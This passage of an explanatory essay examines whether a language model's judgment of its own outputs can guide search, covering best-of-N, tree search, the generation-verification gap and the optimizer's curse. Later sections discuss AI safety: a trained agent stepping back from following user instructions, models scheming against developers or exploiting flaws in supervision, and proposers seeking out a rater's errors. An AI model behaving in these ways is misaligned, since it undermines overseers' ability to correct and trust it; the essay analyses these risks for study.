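# Does a language model's self-evaluation work as a general evaluator for goal-directed search?

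## How a model judges its own outputs and how search uses the judgment

Self-evaluation is a language model's judgment of its own output. A program can ask a model the same question many times, have the model judge each answer, and use those judgments to decide which answers to keep, extend or discard. This kind of search needs no human grader or answer key. It is a harder test of the model's judgment than ordinary grading, because a program that looks through hundreds of answers for the highest score will also find answers that the model overrates. How accurate the judgments remain during search, and on how many kinds of task, affects how much extra computation can improve an AI system and what sort of outputs it produces along the way.

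### Why one question gets several answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. To produce an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, from sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Sampling gives different answers on different runs, and an early token can determine the rest of the answer. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. About 60% of its step-by-step attempts had already failed after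 the first step, that is, after the first three words.

Suppose we ask a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, but not both. The correct answer is 41, because there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and the 6 multiples of 15 must be subtracted from each count. Subtracting the 6 only once gives 47, and not subtracting them at all gives 53. Suppose also that eight samples from the model give 41 three times, 47 four times and 53 once.

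Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, here 3 in 8, or 37.5%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@8 is 100%, since the pool contains a correct answer. Of the 28 possible pairs, 10 contain only wrong answers, so pass@2 is 18/28, or 64%. In general, with c correct answers among n samples, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The simpler calculation 1 − (5/8)² gives 61% for pass@2, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this method consistently underestimates pass@k.

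Drawing more samples is the simplest way to use more test-time compute, the computation used while a trained model answers. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), the share of software issues that a model solved at least once rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. This share is called pass@N, where N is the number of samples. The gain is still large for recent models. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of work at a computer's command line, pass@5 exceeds pass@1 by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 for Fable 5.1, according to *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026). Returns diminish because, once the easier problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more samples (*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, 2026). Pass@N also measures only whether a correct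 answer is among the samples, so a way to identify that answer is still needed.

### Forms of self-evaluation, from cheap to dear

The self-evaluation that needs the least extra computation uses the token probabilities the model already produces when it generates an answer. A program can multiply them, or average their logarithms so that long answers aren't penalized for their length, and treat the result as the model's confidence. Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkBooster*, a software library for comparing such methods, count the overhead as negligible. However, most commercial providers return only the text, without the probabilities. Likelihood also depends on wording as well as truth. For example, "41" and "the answer is forty-one" are the same answer, but the probability is split between them.

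Asking the model directly whether an answer is true avoids the wording problem. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early study of the subject, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled an answer, showed the model the question and the answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and measured the probability of (A), which they called P(True). This takes one more pass over the text and a single token of output. On trivia, arithmetic, word problems, code and text completion, answers with P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than answers in general, and the advantage grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, most values were near 50%. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped more on short answers than on long ones.

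Much of that study concerns calibration, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% should be right 70% of the time. A search depends mostly on how the judge ranks the answers. If a judge halved all its probabilities, it would be badly calibrated, but a search for the highest one would still pick the same answer. The same question can also serve as a training target. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) trains a model to answer "Yes" or "No" to "Is the answer correct?" and ranks solutions by the probability of "Yes".

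A program can instead ask the model for a score, such as one from 1 to 10. Whole-number scores produce ties, so *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A model that puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9 yields 8.4. If the probabilities are unavailable, the program can ask several times and take the mean, but scoring eight answers five times each takes forty model calls instead of eight.

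Scores given one at a time also lack a common scale. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, argue that this is why models overrate plausible wrong answers seen in isolation, and they have the model compare answers in pairs. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for 8 answers and 8,128 for 128, so their method runs a tournament that focuses on pairs with similar running scores. Buvanesh and colleagues group answers at random and have the model score four together in one call. They illustrate this with a competition problem whose correct answer is 1/576. One wrong solution reached 576 by assuming, without justification, that the unknowns exceed 1. The model gave this solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when judging it alone, but a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 when judging it in groups of four. In the call they reproduce, the group included a correct solution, and the conflict between the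 two final answers exposed the assumption. There would be no such conflict in a group where all four solutions shared a mistake.

The form of self-evaluation that takes the most compute is a written check, in which the model works through the answer in prose before giving a verdict. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that written checks were steadier than a bare probability of "Correct", particularly for mid-sized models. But Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that such a check can take as much compute as generating another answer, which leaves less for sampling. The ranking by compute is only rough, since a written check may end in a score, and models often reason in writing before they compare answers.

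### What a search does with the scores

Best-of-N is the plainest procedure. The program samples N complete answers, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that the model marks its eight answers to the counting problem like this:

| Sample | Answer | Correct | Model's own mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | no | 7 |
| 2 | 41 | yes | 9 |
| 3 | 47 | no | 10 |
| 4 | 53 | no | 2 |
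| 5 | 41 | yes | 5 |
| 6 | 47 | no | 4 |
| 7 | 41 | yes | 8 |
| 8 | 47 | no | 6 |

The marks are informative, since correct answers average 7.3 and wrong ones 5.8. Best-of-8 still returns sample 3, which is wrong. A majority vote, which needs no judge, also returns 47, the most common answer. Voting works only where answers can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or most programs.

Tree search uses the scores before the answers are complete. In the version that Buvanesh and colleagues use, the program starts up to 128 solutions. In each of four rounds, it extends every solution by at most 2,048 tokens, has the model score how likely each is to end well, and drops the lowest-scoring quarter. If it starts with 128 and none finishes early, the rounds leave 96, 72, 54 and then 41, which the program completes and scores. Beam search is the variant that keeps a fixed number at each stage.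 Pruning saves the compute needed to finish unpromising attempts, but a scoring mistake can remove a good partial solution for the rest of the search. Such mistakes matter less in best-of-N, which uses scores only for the final choice.

Using a model's own judgments to guide a tree search goes back to two papers from 2023. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 propose intermediate equations in the Game of 24 and label each resulting position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search kept the best five positions at each step, and success rose from 4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning to 74%. They also described a depth-first version that follows the most promising line until its score falls too low, then backtracks.

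*Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) scores each reasoning step as P^λ × C^(1−λ), where P is the probability of generating the step, C is the model's probability that the step is correct, and λ sets the balance between them. On the GSM8K set of mathematical word problems, with several chains of reasoning, this method reached 85.5% accuracy using 550,000 tokens, while majority voting reached 80.4% using 7,400. On a smaller model, with nearly equal token budgets, the method reached 46.1% and majority voting 41.8%.

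Revision works on one answer at a time. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) describes Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model alternates between giving feedback on its own answer and rewriting it. In the version that Yang and colleagues test, the model criticizes its answer, then rewrites it unless the verdict is a pass. They calculate that revision changes accuracy by (1 − p)r − pd, where p is the share of first answers that are correct, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of correct answers that it spoils. Accuracy therefore improves only when p is below r/(r + d). If revision repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of correct ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 6 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 6.

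In aggregation, the model reads several of its earlier answers and writes a new one that combines them. The program repeats this over random subsets of the earlier answers until it has a new pool, and may run the whole cycle several times. This requires no explicit score, because the model judges the old answers by choosing what to keep from them. One risk is that correct but unusual answers drop out, and Singh and colleagues observed pass@N falling from round to round as this happened. One remedy is to score the pool between rounds and keep only the better half.

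### Search from outside and search within one chain

An ordinary program controls all these procedures. Welleck and colleagues call such programs meta-generators because they run the model repeatedly as a component. The programmer sets the number of samples and the rule for choosing among them, and can log every score and later compare it with the truth.

Many current models also do something that looks like search within a single long answer. The model tries an approach, writes that a step looks wrong, then goes back and tries another. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists this adjustable depth of reasoning as "internal scaling", separate from parallel sampling and step-by-step refinement. No outside rule picks the highest score, and there may be no score to log. The model abandons one approach and continues another through the same trained next-token prediction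 that produces the rest of the text. An observer can read the written checks but has to infer from the model's behaviour what it is selecting for.

One kind of search can also contain the other. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a single attempt at a mathematics problem can run to 131,072 tokens of reasoning and answer. The model searches within each attempt, and best-of-N is an outer search over the results. Evidence about an outer program's scores therefore does not automatically apply to a single chain of reasoning, even when the same model produces both.

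### The generation-verification gap

Searching with self-evaluation makes sense only if a model is better at choosing among its answers than at producing one. Song and colleagues call the difference the generation-verification gap. It is the accuracy of a model's answers after they have been filtered or reweighted by its own scores, minus the accuracy before. In the counting problem, accuracy before filtering is 37.5%. If the program keeps the four answers with the highest marks, two of the four are correct, and the gap is +12.5 points. If it keeps only the top answer, as best-of-8 does, accuracy is zero and the gap is −37.5 points. Only the severity of the selection differs between the two cases. One problem with made-up marks proves nothing, but the same average drop over many problems would suggest that the judge's highest marks are less trustworthy than the marks just below them.

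Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain by the largest gain possible, because a model that is already 99% accurate can improve by at most one percentage point.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, pass@N minus the accuracy of the selected answer. In the example, this is 100 points, the difference between a perfect judge's accuracy and that of best-of-8. A large value is good under Song and colleagues' definition but bad under this one, so "shortfall from pass@N" is a clearer name for it. Yang and colleagues make a similar separation by expressing final accuracy as coverage (how often the pool contains a correct answer) times conversion (how often the program then returns one). With coverage of 80% and conversion of 70%, final accuracy is 56%, and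 more sampling can directly raise only coverage.

Even in Song and colleagues' sense, the gap probably has several forms. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates at least three. First, a model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France yet fail to name the capital when asked, much as people recognize names they cannot recall. Second, for many computational problems, checking a solution takes less work than finding one. Third, a model may prefer better prose than it can write, although the researcher has no answer key to test that preference against. Some wrong answers are also easier to reject than others, as "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". In self-evaluation, a model mostly judges plausible wrong answers like "London", because the wrong answers it samples are ones to which it gives a fair probability. Consistent with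 this, Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily sort correct from incorrect samples when the samples came from smaller models.

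## What a general evaluator would be, and why it would matter

A positive generation-verification gap on a set of mathematics problems shows that a model's judgments help on those problems, at the amount of selection the researchers tried. A general evaluator's judgments would also have to help with a legal brief or a travel plan, and still help when a program picks the best of a thousand outputs instead of the best of eight. The claim that a model is a general evaluator has four parts, and a model could satisfy some of them without the others.

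### Four properties that can come apart

Range is the variety of tasks on which the model ranks better outputs above worse ones. A model with a wide range can rank proofs, programs, summaries and plans by quality. One with a narrow range might give informative scores for arithmetic and nearly random ones for essays. Researchers can measure ranking accuracy only where they know the right order, so much of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a model could do well and still have a narrow range.

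Robustness is whether the ranking stays accurate when it is used to select the best answers. A judge may order 90% of randomly drawn pairs correctly and still rank a wrong answer first in a large pool, because the few answers it overrates end up near the top. This happened on a small scale in the counting problem.

A judge's target is the property its score tracks. The score might track success or only plausibility, and the two usually agree. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how training can leave the target uncertain. An agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. Similarly, if the correct solutions in a model's training text also tend to be orderly and confident,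 the model could have learned to recognize correctness or just that style. A judge that tracks only plausibility can still have a wide range and stable scores, so the problem is hard to notice from the scores alone. Testing the judge on pairs in which the correct answer is clumsy and the wrong one is polished would reveal it, even without any search.

A model is a retargetable judge if a new prompt gives it a new criterion. Suppose a program has twenty drafts of a letter of complaint. A retargetable judge picks one draft when asked for the most tactful and probably a different one when asked for the most likely to win a refund. A judge that isn't retargetable picks the same draft or a similar one both times, because its scores reflect a single overall impression of quality.

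| Property | If the evaluator is general | If the evaluator is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Choosing by score beats a random choice on most kinds of task | It helps on a few kinds of task and does nothing or harm on others |
| Robustness | The chosen output stays as good or improves as the pool grows | Top scores keep rising while the quality of the chosen output stalls or falls |
| Target | Clumsy correct answers outrank polished wrong ones | Polished wrong answers win |
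| Retargetability | A new criterion in the prompt changes which outputs win, in the right direction | The same outputs win whatever the prompt asks for |

Existing evaluators have these properties to different degrees. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, is about as robust as an evaluator can be, because a search can make millions of attempts without getting a false proof accepted, barring a bug. But Lean evaluates only formal proofs, and any new criterion must be written as a formal statement. The probability that a language model assigns to a text has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can be computed for any text, but it tracks how typical the text is, which is only loosely connected to whether the text is true.

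### From search to goal-directedness

Robustness and target largely determine whether more search gives better answers. Range and retargetability matter more for goal-directedness, the degree to which a system, across varied situations, chooses actions because of their expected effects. The usual argument connecting search to goals starts from a definition by Hubinger and colleagues, who call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it works internally, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

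Best-of-N with self-evaluation fits the definition fairly well if "the system" includes the program as well as the model. The program searches N samples, the score is the objective, and the prompt states the criterion in plain words. The model alone, giving one answer, may not be doing any such search. A safety test of the model alone could therefore find no optimizer even though the finished product contains one.

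Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, raises two problems with the definition. First, it is unclear what counts as an explicit representation, or what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Second, the definition doesn't separate planners such as humans from local optimizers such as gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments. The first problem hardly arises for an outer search, whose program can log every score, but it fully applies to a model that tries and abandons approaches within one chain of reasoning. The second problem applies to both. For example, choosing the highest-scored of eight answers to a mathematics problem satisfies the definition, but few people would call that pursuing a goal.

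There is also an argument that varied tasks favour systems that search. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Choosing one answer from 8 supplies 3 bits, and choosing one from 128 supplies 7. Suppose a system will face K kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training supplies P bits in total. Building the ability to apply x bits of search at run time uses up f(x) of them, and training has to spread the rest over all K situations. Run-time search, by contrast, can put its whole effort into the situation at hand. Each situation then receives

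(P − f(x))/K + x

bits of optimization. To take made-up numbers, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of run-time search cost 50 bits of training. With 10 kinds of situation, a system that never searches gets 100 bits in each, while one that puts everything into search gets 20. With 1,000 kinds of situation, the system that never searches gets 1 bit in each, and the searcher still gets 20. The break-even point is 50 kinds of situation.

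Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model. It simplifies by counting every bit of run-time search as a gain in performance. That is true only if the search uses the right criterion in all K situations, which requires a general evaluator. If only half of the selection went toward real quality, the break-even point in the example would rise from 50 to 100. If the scores were unrelated to quality, search would never break even. A greater variety of situations therefore favours search only if the evaluator stays accurate across them.

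The same paper discusses "hard-coded optimization", in which programmers write the search procedure and the learned network supplies only the objective. In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi worked roughly like this, with a fixed tree search guided by learned heuristics. Self-scored search is similar, except that the language model also proposes the moves. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hard-coding the search might reduce the pressure on a network to develop a hidden search of its own, and might let developers train the objective directly. They added that a learned objective would still be underdetermined in situations unlike those in training. Long written reasoning may work against the first benefit, because it lets a model store and recall intermediate results, which they expected to make search easier to learn.

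Even when a system clearly searches, we are making an assumption if we conclude that it has a coherent goal. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

### Six traits of agency

Ngo divides goal-directedness into six traits, each a matter of degree: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Separating them makes it easier to see which ones self-scored search adds to a model and which it leaves out.

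Combining sampling with a general evaluator adds most to planning, which means considering a wide range of possible courses of action, and to consequentialism, which means choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. Sampling provides the options, and the evaluator's score determines which one is chosen. Both are limited in practice. Samples cover only what the model is likely to write, so eight of them may be eight versions of one idea. In most experiments, the score estimates whether an answer is correct, not what effects the answer would have. But if the candidates are actions, such as commands on a computer, and the model scores them by what it expects each to bring about, the same few lines of best-of-N code select for consequences.

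Flexibility is the ability to adapt a plan as circumstances change. A tree search that can backtrack has some flexibility, but best-of-N has none once it has returned its answer. Coherence means that the whole system works toward the plan it judges best. An outer program enforces a crude version of this by basing every choice on a single score, but the score has to be stable. If a solution's score depends on whether the model evaluates it alone or in a group, as in Buvanesh and colleagues' example, the search has no fixed ordering to follow.

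Search adds almost nothing to the other two traits, scale and self-awareness. Scale is sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future, and self-awareness is the system's understanding that it is part of the world and affects it. If the prompt asks only whether a proof is valid, the score doesn't take next year's consequences into account. With a retargetable judge, though, a user could ask about those consequences by changing a sentence in the prompt.

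Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of the six traits, and a GPS navigator has a little consequentialism because it reroutes drivers around congestion. Best-of-N on mathematics problems belongs somewhere near the navigator, and a model that ranks its own next actions during a long project belongs well above it.

People disagree about whether a good evaluator could exist without goals. Ngo regards agency as a set of capabilities that training has to select for, and can imagine language models that answer questions no human can answer while having none of the six traits. On that view, excellent judgment could remain a passive skill, like the processing in the human visual system. But Ngo also argues that the traits could be spread over several components, and that a group can be much more agentic than any of its members. He expects economic pressure to favour agentic systems because they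 are more useful. A developer with a passive evaluator that worked across many domains would have most of what is needed to build an agent, since the proposals and the loop are comparatively easy to supply.

### Other routes to goals, and the problem of long tasks

An outer loop is only one way a language model can come to behave as if it had goals. The model can also imitate the many people with goals in its training text. A user can ask it to predict what someone did to bring about a stated result, and then act on the prediction. Reinforcement learning can train goal-directed behaviour into the model by rewarding outputs that achieve some result. More speculatively, next-token prediction might itself favour some internal planning, because a model that plans what to work out can predict better, and this planning might carry over to other uses.

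The routes differ in where the criterion is, and so in how easy it is to inspect. In an outer loop, the criterion is a sentence in a prompt, together with the model's interpretation of it. After reinforcement learning, it may be spread through the weights. Developers now routinely combine the two routes, so a system with a readable scoring prompt may also use other criteria.

Long tasks give another reason to expect evaluation and goal-directedness to grow together, because a system has to judge when to reconsider its plan. A programmer chasing a bug may give up on one fix, then on the function that contains it, and finally ask whether anyone needs the feature at all. Each time, the programmer steps back to a higher-level aim and reconsiders how to serve it. A system that never did this would follow its first idea to the end, however bad it was, and one that did it after every move would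 spend its time reconsidering. The best time to step back is when reconsidering would first change the plan, because any delay after that means more work on a plan the system would have changed, and reconsidering sooner has no effect.

Finding that moment is a problem of evaluation. The system has to compare a half-finished attempt with alternatives it hasn't tried, which may be different kinds of task. Tree search does a simple version of this when it backtracks or drops weak partial solutions, but it can't abandon the problem it was given for a better use of the time.

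The worry is that training on long tasks could teach a skill without that limit. Stepping back is useful at every level of planning and in every domain, so training would give a system a lot of varied practice at it, and skills learned that way tend to generalize. A system that had learned it very generally might eventually step back from "do what the user asks" and consider whether that instruction is worth its effort. If the system had behaved well only because it never considered this, its behaviour could change.

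Each step of this argument is plausible, but the conclusion needs all of them, and humans are a counterexample to at least one. People complete projects that take years while rarely re-examining their highest priorities, and many keep a career or a habit mainly because they already have it. Skill at long tasks therefore doesn't require unlimited stepping back, at least up to human level. Researchers could also test the idea on existing agents by pausing an agent mid-task, having one copy reconsider its approach while another carries on, and seeing whether the agent would have stepped back at the right time. Repeating this in domains where the agent had little training would show how far the skill generalizes.

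### Can a new evaluator redirect the whole system?

If one replaceable part determines a system's aim, people may be able to control the system by replacing that part. Some alignment researchers see inference-time search this way. A search system generates many attempts and prunes them using an evaluator that is easy to swap, either the model's own judgment against a target in the prompt or an outside tool such as a proof checker. If much of future capability came from this kind of search, changing the prompt or the evaluator would redirect much of that capability.

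Others agree that this describes near-future systems but find it less reassuring. A new prompt could already redirect an ordinary chatbot. They argue that if this remained true all the way to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem. No model would have schemed against its developers or exploited consistent mistakes in their supervision. They think this outcome is possible. But a plan to make AI safe by redirecting its search is meant for cases where something has gone wrong, and in those cases nobody can assume that the model will apply the criterion it reads.

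The disagreement comes partly from treating independent checkers and self-evaluation as the same kind of evaluator. A proof checker gives the same verdict whatever goals the model has learned. With self-evaluation, a developer can change the prompt, but the same weights still interpret it. If the model actually scores plausibility, prompting it for the safest plan will produce the plan that most plausibly looks safe.

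The evaluator also controls only part of the result. Best-of-8 contributes 3 bits of selection to an answer that may involve hundreds of token choices, and the model makes all those choices before scoring begins, so a new evaluator can choose only among the candidates the model offers. A model that is better at proposing solutions relies less on generating and pruning candidates, so swapping its evaluator changes less. Easy control is therefore most realistic for systems with weak proposals and heavy pruning, which also depend most on the evaluator's robustness.

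### Searching for high ratings

A more radical criticism is that searching for highly rated plans is a bad design whatever the criterion. If one part of a system proposes plans only to get high ratings from another part, a business plan that the rater mistakes for profitable serves the proposer as well as a profitable one. In a large enough space of plans, the rater will mistakenly give some of them enormous ratings, and a thorough search will return one of those. Decision theorists call the milder everyday version the optimizer's curse. The more options someone compares, the more the estimated value of the one they choose tends to exceed its real value.

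According to this criticism, improving the proposer and the rater together doesn't help, because a smarter proposer also understands more of the rater's weaknesses. Simplifying the goal doesn't help either, because even a rater of plans for planting flowers has exploitable flaws. The suggested alternative is a system that cares about the result itself. For example, someone who chooses among four restaurants by imagining each meal rates the options without looking for the menu that would best deceive her.

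Critics reply that this argument compares a realistic rater with an idealized alternative. Nobody knows how to build a perfect rater or instil a goal perfectly, and a system with slightly wrong goals may also find plans that satisfy them in unwanted ways. Defenders answer that an agent with somewhat imperfect values can still act well, whereas a proposer that aims for high ratings actively looks for the rater's mistakes.

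A related objection is that any planner has to choose among the plans it considers, so ruling out most possible plans reduces the danger without removing it. People have reasoned their way into cults and destructive ideologies even when no one was deliberately deceiving them. Defenders reply that people usually consider only a few options, that most of the skill lies in thinking of good ones, and that a planner that understood the optimizer's curse would avoid searches likely to turn up plans that fool it. The objectors doubt that this restraint would last, because a very capable AI might have to do as much searching as a whole human society, and systems that search harder may outcompete those that limit their search.

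Much of this dispute is about scale and where the candidates come from. On both counts, a model that judges a few of its own samples is less likely to exploit the judge's weaknesses than the imagined proposer. In best-of-N, the model samples as it would without a judge, so nothing steers its samples toward those weaknesses. The chance of returning a particular type of output is at most N times its chance in a single sample. If one sampled answer in a million would fool the judge, best-of-128 returns such an answer at most about once in 7,800 problems.

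There is no such protection against ordinary mistakes, because they are common among the samples, as 47 was in the counting problem. When the same misunderstanding leads the model to produce a wrong answer and then approve it, eight samples are plenty to find such an answer. An adversarial output in this setting is usually a common error that the model judges to be correct, and producing it requires no intent to deceive.

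Some changes to the procedure bring it closer to the imagined proposer. Larger pools make rare overratings more likely to appear, and a tree search that repeatedly extends its highest-scored fragments can build on an early overrating. Revision brings the procedure closer still, because the model reads the criticism before it rewrites and can remove whatever drew the objection without fixing the underlying mistake. Training the model on its own scores brings it closest, because the proposals shift toward what the judge approves, and a once-rare type of answer can become common.

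### What each kind of evaluator would mean for capability and risk

A judge with all four properties would turn extra compute into better results on almost any task a user could describe, limited mainly by whether the pool contained a good candidate. It would also make the system more goal-directed, because the same loop could choose actions for their expected results in situations it hadn't been prepared for. The most important safety questions would then be about the criterion, including who writes it and what it leaves out. Ngo points out that a highly agentic AI with the goal of remaining subordinate to humans might never seek influence over them. Equally capable search with a careless criterion could do great harm, because it would satisfy the criterion effectively in ways its author had never considered.

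How a narrow judge affects search depends on the kind of errors it makes. If its scores are mostly noise, search wastes compute and returns an answer about as good as a single sample. If it consistently overrates certain mistakes, search can return a worse answer than a single sample would. Users may also find these mistakes harder to catch, because search has selected answers that look right.

A model is likely to judge some things better than others, and some uneven combinations are more dangerous than a judge that is poor at everything. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a trained agent's capabilities might carry over to new situations while its objective does not. Similarly, in self-scored search, a judge might be able to tell in many domains whether a plan will work, but in only a few whether the plan is acceptable. Given more compute, an agent with such a judge would get better at achieving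 results without getting correspondingly better at noticing when it should stop.

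## The statistics of choosing by an imperfect judge

Suppose that every score equals the output's true quality plus a random error, and that the errors average zero. Each score is then right on average, but the highest score in a pool tends to be too high, because an output with a large positive error is more likely to come first. This is the optimizer's curse. If eight answers are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one mark, the top score exceeds the true quality by 1.4 marks on average. With 128 answers, the average excess is 2.6 marks. The errors do no harm when all the answers are equally good, but they can when the pool mixes right and wrong answers. If most of the pool is wrong, the wrong answers have more chances to get a large positive error than the right ones.

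### When the best wrong answer catches up

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to estimate how wide a beam search should be. In its model, one of n candidates is correct and has quality μ_c. The other n − 1 are wrong and all have the same lower quality μ_w, so the gap in quality is Δ = μ_c − μ_w. The judge's score for each candidate is its quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ.

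The chance that a normal error exceeds x standard deviations shrinks roughly as exp(−x²/2). The largest error among the n − 1 wrong candidates should therefore lie near the x that about one of them exceeds, where (n − 1) × exp(−x²/2) = 1. Solving for x gives √(2 log(n − 1)), with natural logarithms, so the best wrong candidate has an expected score of about

μ_w + σ√(2 log(n − 1)).

The correct candidate has only one draw and gets no such bonus, so its expected score stays at μ_c. The bonus equals the gap Δ when the pool has

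n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

candidates. In a larger pool, the best wrong candidate has the higher expected score. Because n̂ depends exponentially on the square of Δ/σ, a slightly better judge can support a much larger pool.

| Δ/σ | Limit n̂ | Pool size at which the exact averages cross |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | about 5 |
| 2 | 8.4 | about 28 |
| 3 | 91 | about 440 |

The last column uses exact averages for the normal distribution, because the square-root formula overstates the bonus in small pools. For seven wrong candidates, the formula gives 1.97σ instead of the exact 1.35σ.

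### A test with two judges

Dalal and colleagues tested the idea on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, a search of width k drew k continuations of each of its k partial solutions and kept the best k of the resulting k². They used widths 1 to 4, so the widest search chose among up to 16 candidates at each of up to 24 steps.

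One judge was the model's own confidence, measured by perplexity, which is calculated from its token probabilities and is lower when the model is more confident. The other was a separate model trained to estimate whether each reasoning step is correct.

| Model | Own perplexity, width 1 | Own perplexity, width 4 | Trained judge, width 1 | Trained judge, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
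| Llama 3.1 | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

When perplexity was the judge, widening the search left Qwen's score unchanged and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. With the trained judge, all three scores rose, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The drops for Llama and Mistral are uncertain, since the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points.

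The experiment is good evidence that the choice of judge matters more than the width of the search, but it is weaker evidence for the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They instead inferred from the results that perplexity supports a width of 1 and the trained judge a width of at least 4. Perplexity is also a crude judge, so its failure doesn't show that a written check by the same model would fail.

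### Does search past the limit do harm?

The paper's abstract describes n̂ as a point beyond which search degrades performance, but a later remark describes this limit as conservative and notes that search may keep helping past it. The model's assumptions support the later remark. With Δ/σ = 2 and a pool of 8, close to the limit, the top-scored candidate is correct 71% of the time, compared with 13% for a random pick. In a pool of 128, fifteen times the limit, the top-scored candidate is still correct 29% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random pick. The limit therefore marks roughly where the best wrong answer's score matches the correct answer's on average, and choosing by score remains much better than picking at random beyond it.

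Even the fall from 71% to 29% results from assuming that every pool contains exactly one correct candidate, which means larger pools have a smaller share of correct ones. Real sampling is closer to giving each answer a fixed chance of being correct. If that chance is 20% and Δ/σ is only 1, best-of-N accuracy rises to 47% at N = 8 and 75% at N = 128, although n̂ is 2.6.

Let q(s) be the share of correct outputs among all outputs with score s. When best-of-N returns an output with score s, that output is correct with probability q(s). A larger N can only raise the winning score, so if q(s) never falls as s rises, best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. This condition always holds when the judge's errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every output, however large that variance is.

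*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests how purely random errors in a checker affect accuracy. A small model answered 512 GSM8K problems 32 times each, and a program chose among the answers using a perfect checker with some of its verdicts reversed at random. With no reversals, accuracy was 77.2%, the same as pass@32. Reversing 10% of the verdicts cut it to 53.1%, and reversing 30% cut it to 28.7%. At 50%, the verdicts carried no information and accuracy was 21.1%, about the same as taking a single sample without any selection. A checker that looked only at the format of the answer did no better, at 21.3%.

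A judge does harm, then, only if the outputs it scores highest are wrong more often than those it scores just below them. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, equal random noise can't explain them, and some wrong reasoning steps must have had systematically low perplexity. Bland steps that make no specific claim might be one example.

Dalal and colleagues examined 25 questions that a single sample got right and the width-4 search got wrong, and found that the wrong solutions had the higher scores. This doesn't show whether the scoring errors are random or systematic, because a search for high scores returns high-scoring solutions in either case. A better test would compare the accuracy of the highest-scored solutions with that of solutions scored just below them.

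They also treat a small margin between the top two candidates as a warning that the judge can't support a wide search. In one subject, the margin was less than 0.1 in 44.3% of 2,770 selections. But two correct continuations can also have nearly equal scores, so the pilot run they recommend, comparing width 2 with width 1, is more informative. They also suggest subtracting the estimated bonus from the top score. This alone wouldn't change which candidate wins within a pool, but it could help a program compare winners from pools of different sizes or decide whether to prefer an unselected answer.

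### A judge that is nearly always right

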